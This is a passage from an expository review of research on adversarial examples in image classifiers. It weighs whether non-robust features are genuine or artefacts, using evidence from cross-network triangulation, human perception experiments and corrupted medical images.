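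Overlap between features can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a study of networks that store which words occur together in internet text, found that interference between correlated features can be constructive. A picture classifier might similarly store "ship" close to "water", so that visible water raises the reading for "ship". This helps as long as ships appear on water, but misleads when one is in dry dock. Like a single feature, such an overlap may reflect a genuine regularity or an artefact of how someone collected the pictures.

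### Larger networks

Most of this evidence comes from toy networks and from classifiers that are small by current standards. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, extended it to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. After adversarial training, an autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity with 2.65% less error, and a simple grammatical task activated 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features. Gorton and Lewis would predict changes in this direction, but the reconstruction gain is small. The attacks altered the numbers that represent each word, not the text itself. The experiment also does not test whether superposition caused the original vulnerability.

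Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist in the largest models because bigger networks also have more concepts to store. They leave open whether interference between features governs attacks on those models.

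## Repeating the test with other networks and learning methods

Crawford and colleagues sorted attacks by retraining networks of one design from new random starts. This exposes the faults of a single network, but the retrained networks still share a design, a training set and a learning objective, and an artefact could come from any of these. Buckner recommends applying many different learning methods and settings to the same data, a strategy that sociologists call triangulation. Sociologists don't fully trust any of their many survey methods, but they take an answer more seriously when several very different methods produce it.

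Researchers can train several networks that differ in architecture (the arrangement of their layers), settings or learning objective, and check whether the same feature recurs. An artefact of the training data can recur despite all these changes, so researchers should vary the data too. Buckner points out that until researchers know which choices produce which features, they don't know what to vary.

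### A checkerboard traced to one design choice

Image-generating networks often used to leave a checkerboard pattern in their pictures, most visible where the colours were strong. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the pattern mainly to deconvolution, a step that enlarges a small, coarse picture. Each point of the small picture contributes to a square window of the large one, and neighbouring windows can overlap.

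The overlap is uneven if the width of the windows is not a multiple of the spacing between them. Suppose the windows are three pixels wide and start every two pixels. Along a single row, the last pixel of each window is also the first pixel of the next, so pixels alternately receive paint from one window and from two. In two dimensions these counts multiply, and a patch of the picture receives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1&2\\2&4&2&4\\1&2&1&2\\2&4&2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

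layers of paint. A network could in principle learn to compensate, but Odena and colleagues found that networks struggle to do so completely.

Replacing deconvolution with a plain enlargement of the picture followed by an ordinary convolutional layer removed the checkerboard pattern. The pattern had been present even in untrained networks with random parameters, so the training data could not have caused it. It also appeared in a different type of network that repaints photographs in an artist's style, and the same replacement removed it there.

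The article shows the checkerboard in pictures from four separately published models, so merely counting the networks that agreed would have been misleading. The informative comparison was with a network that enlarged pictures differently. Even this simple case had more than one cause, since windows that overlap evenly can still produce a checkerboard, and so can the layout of a second network that judges the generated pictures during training.

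Checkerboard patterns may also affect adversarial attacks. Image classifiers are usually built from convolutional layers, and calculating a gradient through such a layer involves a deconvolution, so the gradient can have a checkerboard pattern. Some pixels then influence the network's answer far more than their neighbours for no good reason. Odena and colleagues suggest that this may make adversarial examples worse, but they did not test it.

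### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that a genuine feature appears in each trained network with probability 0.9, and an artefact of the design with probability 0.3. If four networks are independent and the feature appears in all of them, the agreement favours "genuine" by

$$\frac{0.9^4}{0.3^4}=\frac{0.6561}{0.0081}=81 \text{ to } 1.$$

The agreement should multiply the odds that the feature is genuine by this likelihood ratio. If all four networks share the flawed design, they either all have the artefact or all lack it, so the probability of four agreements is 0.3 instead of $0.3^4$, and the ratio falls to $0.6561/0.3\approx 2.2$. If the artefact lies in data that all four trained on, like the cameras' noise, it may appear as often as a genuine feature would, which would make the ratio 1.

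The last column of the table shows the result for someone who initially gave the feature a 10% probability of being genuine.

| Possible source of the artefact | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the feature is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Each network's own design, independently | 81 to 1 | 90% |
| A design that all four share | 2.2 to 1 | 20% |
| Data that all four share | 1 to 1 | 10% |

Testing more networks of the same design would not help. A shared flaw would produce the feature in all of them, while a genuine feature is missing from one network in ten. If twelve were tested, finding the feature in all twelve would slightly favour the artefact ($0.9^{12}/0.3\approx0.94$). With four independent networks, the likelihood ratio for a genuine feature drops from 81 to about 3.9 if one network lacks the feature.

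### Transfer between networks

The first evidence of this kind came from attacks that transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that an attack on one network could fool another trained on separate pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared three image classifiers with different architectures (ResNet, DenseNet and Inception) and found that attacks transferred well between them. Those attacks are therefore unlikely to result from a peculiarity of one architecture.

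But all three classifiers learned to predict labels from the same collection of pictures. An artefact in the collection could produce the same transfer, and so could a fault that the networks share because the data gave them similar internal arrangements. Transfer between architectures therefore makes the table's first explanation less likely but doesn't rule out the other two.

### Learning without labels

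Li and colleagues also varied the learning objective. They compared supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict labels, with three self-supervised methods, which learn from the pictures alone:

- In contrastive learning, the network learns to describe two altered copies of one picture similarly and different pictures differently.
- In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture.
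- A diffusion model learns to restore pictures corrupted by random noise.

They rebuilt CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, from the internal features of supervised networks, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. For the robust version, they used a hardened network and let each randomly chosen starting picture change as much as necessary. For the non-robust version, they used an ordinary network and limited the change to a distance of 0.5. A non-robust picture therefore still looks like its random starting picture, and only a faint perturbation is related to its label.

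Li and colleagues trained a network on each version with each method. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features, using the labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures. The table gives their scores as a fraction of the accuracy the same method achieved after training on the original pictures.

| Pictures | Masked | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
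| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

On CIFAR-10, the non-robust pictures were slightly better than the robust ones for supervised learning and much worse for every other method, though still of some use. In another of the experiments, a contrastive network classified 78.51% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If that is typical, a score of 0.433 means an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing.

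Attacks also transferred poorly between learning methods, even when the networks had the same architecture. An attack on the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy from 78.51% to only 70.31%, while a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%. But when Li and colleagues simplified the contrastive attack so that it only pushed the network's internal description of a picture away from that of the original, accuracy fell to 33.20%. They acknowledge that the distinction between learning methods "is not absolute".

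Self-supervised networks have fragile features of their own. Training on perturbations taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% classification accuracy with another contrastive network, but only 18.7% with supervised learning and 10.1% with masked modelling. Perturbations from a diffusion model gave 31.1% with diffusion and between 14% and 18% with the other methods. Those from a masked model were a partial exception, as they were almost as useful to a contrastive network (21.7%) as to another masked model (22.2%).

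### Whether "not real features" follows

Li and colleagues define a feature as truly useful only if it works across learning methods, and score it by the method with which it does worst. They argue that success with one method proves little. For example, if someone stamps a meaningless mark on all the training pictures of one class, a supervised network will learn to classify by the mark. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method, not real features.

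The likelihood example seems at first to support them. If we count the feature as present with supervised learning and absent with the other three methods, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.1^3}{0.3\times0.7^3}=\frac{0.0009}{0.1029}\approx\frac{1}{114},$$

which strongly favours an artefact. But this assumes that a genuine feature would appear with probability 0.9 under every method, and self-supervised methods have little reason to learn a faint pattern. A perturbation of distance 0.5 changes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by a mean square of about 0.00008. The values themselves have a variance of about 0.06. A masked model that reproduced everything except the perturbation would therefore account for about 99.9% of the variation, and its loss would hardly improve if it learned the rest. Diffusion training adds noise that may drown the perturbation, and contrastive training teaches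 the network to ignore many small changes.

If a faint but genuine feature is as likely as an artefact to appear under each self-supervised method, with probability 0.3, then its absence from all three isn't evidence either way. The ratio becomes $0.9/0.3$, or 3 to 1 in favour of "genuine".

Li and colleagues could reply that their robust features also came from a supervised network and still worked with all four methods. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the procedure penalises any feature extracted by supervised learning, but not to the objection about faintness, because the robust pictures could change without limit and their useful content is large enough to see.

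In the example of the cats and dogs, a masked model would struggle to learn either a slight difference in fur or an equally slight difference in camera noise, because both are faint. All four methods would easily learn an artefact as conspicuous as a lens flare. Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that the usefulness of non-robust features depends on the learning objective, but they don't show where the features come from, so they don't establish that the features are "not real".

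When Li and colleagues trained self-supervised networks on the robust version of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a budget of 4 per pixel, accuracy was below 3% for all three methods. They accept that, by their standard, these features are not robust across learning methods either.

### Several ways to solve one task

The philosophers Yao and Hagar argued in 2024 that even networks trained for the same task on similar data need not find the same features. They distinguish three things that scientists call features. A parametric feature is encoded in the network's parameters. A diagnostic feature is a pattern in the input that an interpretation method identifies as important to the network. A real-world feature belongs to the system under study. For example, if an interpretation method highlights the area around a dog's ear, the highlighted pattern is a diagnostic feature. It is not quite the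 same as the ear, since it may include some of the background.

Scientists want real-world features but have to infer them from the other two kinds. There are many candidates, and they often conflict. In cosmology, one way of interpreting networks pointed to peaks in the data and another to voids. People who already know about ears can tell which interpretation makes sense, but scientists looking for something new lack the knowledge to choose. Yao and Hagar conclude that features found this way should be used as tools, not as evidence, and that scientists should be open about how they selected them.

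The 10,000 weak coordinates show that attacks can fail to transfer between two networks even when both rely on genuine features. Suppose that one network averages the first 5,000 coordinates and another averages the last 5,000. Each average has mean $0.02y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{5000}\approx0.014$, so each network is right 92.1% of the time. An attack that shifts only the coordinates used by the first network does not affect the second. If the differences come from the animals' fur, both networks' features are genuine.

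Non-uniqueness therefore makes it equally risky to accept a feature as genuine because one network uses it and to reject it because another does not. Yao and Hagar allow that peaks and voids may both carry information. Their warning applies best to features supported only by inspecting networks, and has less force once someone has tested the feature with a new instrument or an intervention.

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval looks to a network's architecture for reasons to think its features are genuine. A general-purpose network makes few assumptions about its subject, so accurate predictions give little reason to think that its internal features correspond to anything in the system. If scientists instead build established theory into the architecture, they have some reason to expect such a correspondence, though further evidence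 could overturn that expectation. But networks with the same built-in theory may agree because of the theory, so triangulation should include at least one network without it.

### Whether large models converge

Non-uniqueness might matter less if all capable networks learned the same features. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If so, a feature that every capable model found would be more likely to be genuine.

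The evidence depends on how researchers measure agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons larger models can appear more alike than they are. One common score, centred kernel alignment, compares two models' measures of similarity between every pair of items. It gives positive values even for unrelated models when each item is represented by many numbers and the sample of items is small. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by coincidence.

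To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if $\tau$ is 0.4, and zero if $\tau$ is 0.5 or more.

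Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. The correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. A second score, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, kept its correlation of about 0.85. They infer that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of score differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

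Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with far more items. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when the collection had 1,024 items, but only 0.8% when it had 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. When there are more items, the vision model's nearest neighbour may instead be a car in the same pose, and the language model's a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between models of the same kind stayed high as the collection grew.

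Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also cite a 2025 finding by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues that agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data have in common. Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that tests of convergence disagree because they use different criteria, and that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the transfer of attacks depends more on the learning objective than on the architecture.

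*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that convergence would not be enough even if the measurements were beyond doubt, because models can converge on a spurious correlation. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds both to cats and to the noise of the camera that photographed them, correlations alone cannot show whether it represents cats or "cats or camera noise".

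Comparing vision models with language models could in principle help with the camera noise example, because a language model could not have learned camera noise from captions. But the two kinds of model agree only on broad categories, and non-robust features are faint details. Vision models agree with one another much more closely, though those trained on the same photographs may also have learned the same camera noise.

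## Comparing the network's features with human perception

Unlike vision models, people learn to recognise cats largely by looking at living ones. If a perturbation that pushes a network towards "cat" also makes a picture look more like a cat to people, the network and the people probably use the same feature.

Papers on adversarial attacks often describe the perturbations as imperceptible to humans. This empirical claim raises two questions, whether people notice the change and whether it affects what they think the picture shows. People can notice a change and dismiss it as noise, or miss a change that still influences their answer.

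### Whether people notice the change

Some researchers judge how people perceive altered images without testing anyone. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* calculates two standard image-similarity scores and calls a change imperceptible if both exceed thresholds from an earlier study. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) uses a model as a stand-in for people to estimate how quickly they would stop recognising heavily altered pictures. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used a more careful method, a pilot experiment in which people tried to tell images apart, and confirmed that its perturbations were too small to notice.

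When researchers have tested people, their ability to spot attacked pictures has varied widely between attacks. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared attacked pictures with the originals side by side. They identified the attacked picture 4.2% of the time for one attack and 94.5% for another. The first figure could fall so far below 50% because they could also answer that both pictures looked clean. If they had been forced to choose, their answers might have shown that they faintly perceived a difference.

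*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. People looked through 50 pictures, half of them attacked, and tried to spot the attacked ones. They flagged 42% of these when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. These rates need to be compared with the share of clean pictures flagged by mistake, because someone who flagged 27.4% of all the pictures at random would be expected to catch the same share of attacked ones. People flagged a larger share of clean pictures by mistake when the limit was 8 than when it was 16.

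### A glimpse of the picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images altered to fool networks also fool people who see them only briefly. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because such attacks are more likely to transfer to a system the attacker cannot inspect. They also added a layer to the networks that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for people to see the change.

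The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The exposure was short because people with unlimited time label nearly every picture correctly, which would hide a small effect of the attack. A short exposure also gives the brain little time to send signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones. This makes human vision more like the networks in the study, which pass information in only one direction.

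A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making the picture harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the object. Scrambling the perturbation's pixels would be a weaker control, because people might find the resulting fine noise easier to ignore. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

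People made more mistakes with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. The evidence for this was strong for cats versus dogs and broccoli versus cabbage, and borderline for spiders versus snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and apparently the same data. It reports an increase in the error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points and a moderately large standardised effect of 0.66 (Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation).

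Flipping is an imperfect control, because a perturbation that lines up with the object may hide its important parts more effectively than a flipped one. When another 50 people classified the cats and dogs without a time limit, they still made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones (13.5% against 8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

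Another condition in the 2018 experiment controls for this by making both answers wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make people favour "dog", yet they chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The bias was clear in their faster answers but not significant in the slowest third.

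### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) let people look at pictures for as long as they liked. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", meaningless-looking patterns built from scratch that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. In eight experiments with 1,800 people, most participants matched the machine more often than chance. Even with 48 labels to choose from, 88% did so, as did 90% when the question was simply "What is this?"

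Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these are percentages of participants, not of answers. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random gets one match on average, so participants with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they all guessed at random. Of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, none matched the network on as many as half the pictures.

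Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed. They also ran new experiments, including one in which 200 people labelled ten of these pictures. The first four rows of the table come from the original data and the last two from that experiment.

| Labels on offer | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label and one random label | 74.2% | 50% |
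| Network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Network's label and three random labels | 49.8% | 25% |
| Network's label and three similar-looking things | 28.5% | 25% |

The network classifies one of the ten pictures, which contains a glowing orange curve, as a volcano with over 99% confidence. People readily choose "volcano" too when none of the alternatives is associated with orange. When the alternatives are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", the curve no longer gives them a clear reason to choose "volcano" over the others.

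A simple calculation shows how much the wrong labels matter. On 21 of the 48 pictures, people agreed with the network no more often than chance. Suppose that those pictures told them nothing, and that for the other 27 they could narrow the answer to six labels but no further. With all 48 labels on offer, they would match the network on

$$\frac{21\times\frac{1}{48}+27\times\frac16}{48}\approx 10.3\%$$

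of the pictures. With one random alternative, they would have to guess on the 27 only when the alternative was among the other five plausible labels, which happens 5 times in 47. They would then match the network on

$$\frac{21\times\frac12+27\times\left(1-\frac12\cdot\frac{5}{47}\right)}{48}\approx 75.1\%$$

of the pictures. Both results are close to what the participants achieved, although nobody in this calculation ever recognises what the network "sees". If all the alternatives were plausible, agreement would fall to chance, much as it did in the experiment.

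People's agreement with the network also depends on which pictures are used. Dujmović and colleagues replaced the ten pictures with others that the same algorithm had made for the same ten classes, choosing those that people had rated least like their class. Agreement fell below chance, though the network was just as confident. The researchers also generated their own pictures, with patterns resembling television static, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

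Agreement among networks also did not predict agreement with people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the wrong labels were similar-looking things, two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of the pictures, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10%. This counts against Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class whenever an attack is visible and transfers well.

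People could not name the pictures freely in any of these experiments. Even when asked "What is this?", they chose from a list. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily have identified the target classes without one, but they point out that the networks faced the same restriction. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is a dog, but a classifier cannot express that difference. The results are therefore better evidence that people see a resemblance to the target class than that they recognise the picture as a member of it.

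### Small perturbations without time pressure

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues capped the change to each pixel at values from 2 to 16, similar to the caps used in machine learning research, and set no time limit. They showed people two copies of the same picture with different perturbations, so that the original object would not determine the answer.

In the most convincing experiment, 389 participants compared two altered copies of the same image. For example, both copies might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and the one that looked more like a truck in others. Anyone who just preferred the sharper or less distorted copy would choose the same one both times, and so would agree with the networks half the time on average. Participants chose the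 copy that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

Two similar experiments also found a bias, but each had a weakness that this one avoids. In the first, people chose the more catlike of two cat pictures, and the perturbation might have influenced them only by making the cat sharper. In the second, people chose between a picture with the perturbation and a copy with the perturbation flipped left to right. The unflipped version looked more distorted, though a further test suggested that people were not choosing on that basis.

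The effect on people is much smaller than the effect on networks. At a perturbation budget of 2, people chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials ($d=0.18$), compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to build the attack. If we assume that the perturbation determines the answer on some trials and that answers on the rest are random, it determined 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's. It would take about 2,500 trials for a rate of 52% to lie two standard errors above chance. Nobody could detect an effect this small by looking at a few pictures, so the common impression that perturbations don't affect people is poor evidence that they don't.

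People may have been responding partly to edges in the perturbations. Participants strongly preferred perturbations from self-attention networks to those from convolutional networks ($d=0.91$). Self-attention networks combine information from across the whole picture, while convolutional networks build it up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people tended to prefer whichever perturbation had the stronger edges.

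### Changes that people can name

Perturbations built against adversarially trained networks have a far larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet50 with adversarially trained versions of the same network. They showed 119 people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The largest perturbations in their main comparison moved a picture a straight-line distance of 30, which is about 20 steps per value on the 0–255 scale when spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart.

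At this distance, attacks on one of the hardened networks stopped people from choosing the original category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Attacks of the same size on the ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in part of a real photograph from the target category had almost none either. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste did not cause it.

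Veerabadran and colleagues did find that attacks on ordinary networks influenced people, even with smaller perturbation limits. The two results are compatible. Veerabadran's team attacked several networks together and asked people to compare two copies of one picture, which can reveal a very slight preference. When people instead assign a single picture to one of nine categories, the original object determines nearly every answer, so a preference that slight would not show up.

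Whether perturbations made with adversarially trained networks fool people depends partly on how the true label is defined. In Tramèr and colleagues' account, a panel of people decides the label, so a dog picture altered until most people call it a bird has become a picture of a bird, and a network that answers "bird" is right. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this by treating the original label as correct and keeping their changes small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still give it. Gaziv and colleagues' results are better read as evidence that adversarial training leaves a network relying on features that people also use.

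### Pictures that only the network recognises

A network may respond to the same changes as people and still ignore things that people consider essential. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for such cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted random noise until its activity in one layer of a network closely matched the activity produced by a real photograph. All later layers then respond almost identically to both images, and the network gives them the same label. They call the adjusted noise a "model metamer", after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people.

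Groups of about 20 people sorted these pictures into 16 categories. For all ten standard networks, people easily recognised metamers from the early layers but did little better than chance with those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with networks that recognise spoken words.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Even so, people recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks less well than real photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have metamers that were significantly easier to recognise.

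Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of standard networks, and people's success with a set of metamers closely tracked that of other networks. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, which makes these failures more like network faults than artefacts of the shared data. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. For some groups of networks, people could recognise metamers that matched every member at once, and other networks recognised these well even when they came from late layers.

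Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested hardened networks with pictures that look more like objects. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two would classify differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

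Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures built to make it disagree with another network. Every human answer matched exactly one network in the pair, so the average over the four had to be 50%. The informative result is that no network did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86%.

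In their other, more telling comparison on the same pictures, 17 hardened networks that had not been used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people more often. The gap may be narrower on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues chose pictures on which robust networks disagree but could not choose pictures on which people disagree. They note that individual people may also have peculiar weaknesses, which researchers cannot find because they cannot compute gradients through a brain. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) pursues a related idea by generating pictures on networks' category boundaries to get different answers from different people.

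### From shared features to genuine ones

In the example of cats and dogs photographed with two cameras, a person who has never seen those photographs cannot have learned that one camera's noise goes with cats. If an attack on the network makes pictures look more catlike to that person, the perturbation must contain something besides that noise. Like the response of a network trained on different data, a human response therefore makes some artefacts less likely.

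If a perturbation makes both people and a network more likely to answer "cat", that does not show that the feature it adds belongs to cats. People can learn misleading associations from the world, as networks do from photographs. Elsayed and colleagues removed pictures with large green lawns from their experiment because almost all of them showed dogs. A person who had noticed this could have used the colour to guess "dog". A perturbation that added green might then have biased both the person and the network towards that answer, although a lawn is not part of a dog.

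Some current models give the same wrong answers about visual illusions as people do. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two models, Haiku and Sonnet, on the kind of figures that make equal things look unequal to people. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked about the physical fact, but 87% to 89% of the time when asked about appearance, even if the question stated the truth. This is weak evidence that models and people see in the same way, because the models may have learned from text what people report seeing. It still shows that a model and a person can agree on how a figure looks when that appearance doesn't match the figure itself.

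People may also be responding to a different feature from the one the network mainly uses. An attack changes many features at once and can leave faint traces of robust ones, as in Goh's experiment. The slight human bias at a budget of 2 might come entirely from such traces, such as slightly stronger edges, while the network responds mainly to something people never detect. Researchers could test this by removing the robust part of a perturbation and checking whether the bias remains.

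A lack of human response to a perturbation is even less informative. Zhou and Firestone point out that people may miss a perturbation because of the limits of their eyes or the screen, whereas a network receives the pixel values directly. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the whole explanation, since changes of colour or pose that anyone can see also mislead networks. This is good evidence that networks and people classify objects differently, but it does not show that the networks' features are artefacts. People may ignore a visible pattern because they have never needed it.

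People would probably miss differences as faint as those in the cats and dogs example whether they came from the fur or from the cameras, so their failure to notice them would not favour either explanation. Likewise, if no radiologist can see a pattern in X-rays, that does not show whether the pattern is genuine or an artefact. X-rays from a different machine would be better evidence than having another person look.

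## Changing the conditions: medical images

Medical images are well suited to checking whether a pattern persists when the scanner, hospital or image processing changes, because many hospitals scan the same organs with different machines. The check can mislead if the new conditions have the same flaw as the old ones, or if they damage both genuine and spurious patterns.

### Non-robust features in five medical tasks

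In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks learn non-robust features from medical images and whether those features still help when image quality changes. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images in small standard sizes: stained slides of bowel tissue, cross-sections of the retina, chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, CT slices showing different organs, and breast ultrasound scans.

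For each dataset they trained three networks of one design, a 16-layer WideResNet, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The first network learned from the original images. The second learned only from attacked images labelled with the attack's target, as in the relabelling test. The attack took 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards a random class and could change each pixel value by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale. The third network went through adversarial training with the same budget, which lowered the loss

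$$\ell\big(y, f(x)\big)+5\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^\star)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the network's probabilities change when an attack adds the perturbation $\delta^\star$, so it penalises the network for relying on features that a small change can reverse. Mouton and colleagues tried between 12 and 32 combinations of training settings for each network, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences.

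To change the conditions, they used the corrupted test images from *MedMNIST-C*, which Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built to imitate faults in real equipment. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and coarse pixels. The tissue slides also get blur, air bubbles, stain deposits and changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, while the retinal scans get blur, speckle noise and reduced contrast. Each fault comes in five strengths.

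The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate. "Ordinary" means the network trained on the original images, so it can use all features. A dash marks a result that Mouton and colleagues show only in a bar chart.

| Images | Chance | Non-robust features only | Ordinary | Hardened | Ordinary, corrupted images | Hardened, corrupted images | Hardened, under attack |
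|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 11% | 59.24% | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans | 25% | – | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% | 59.00% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 50% | 81.62% | – | 83.68% | – | – | 73.85% |
| CT organ slices | 9% | – | – | 73.71% | – | – | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 50% | – | – | 74.75% | – | – | 64.79% |

Accuracy from non-robust features alone was well above chance on all five tasks. On unaltered images, the ordinary network was the most accurate on every task, and hardening lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points. On corrupted images, the hardened network was 8 to 33 points more accurate than the ordinary one on every task except pneumonia. The ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted retinal scans was 27.72%, barely better than guessing. Under attack, the ordinary networks classified almost no images correctly.

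Pneumonia is an exception, because the network trained only on non-robust features also did well on the corrupted X-rays. A feature that an attacker can easily reverse may therefore still be predictive after ordinary changes in image quality.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice of network should depend on where a hospital will use it. They would leave the non-robust features in if conditions will stay the same and accuracy matters most, but would train the network to avoid them if conditions may change or doctors need to understand its answers.

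Random targets can leak weak traces of robust features into the training set, as Goh found with CIFAR-10, and this may account for part of the 59.24% relabelling result on tissue slides. The pneumonia X-rays have only two classes, so choosing a wrong target at random is the same as using the stricter fixed shift. If the X-ray targets were always the wrong class, the 81.62% is the more convincing result.

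### What corrupted images can show

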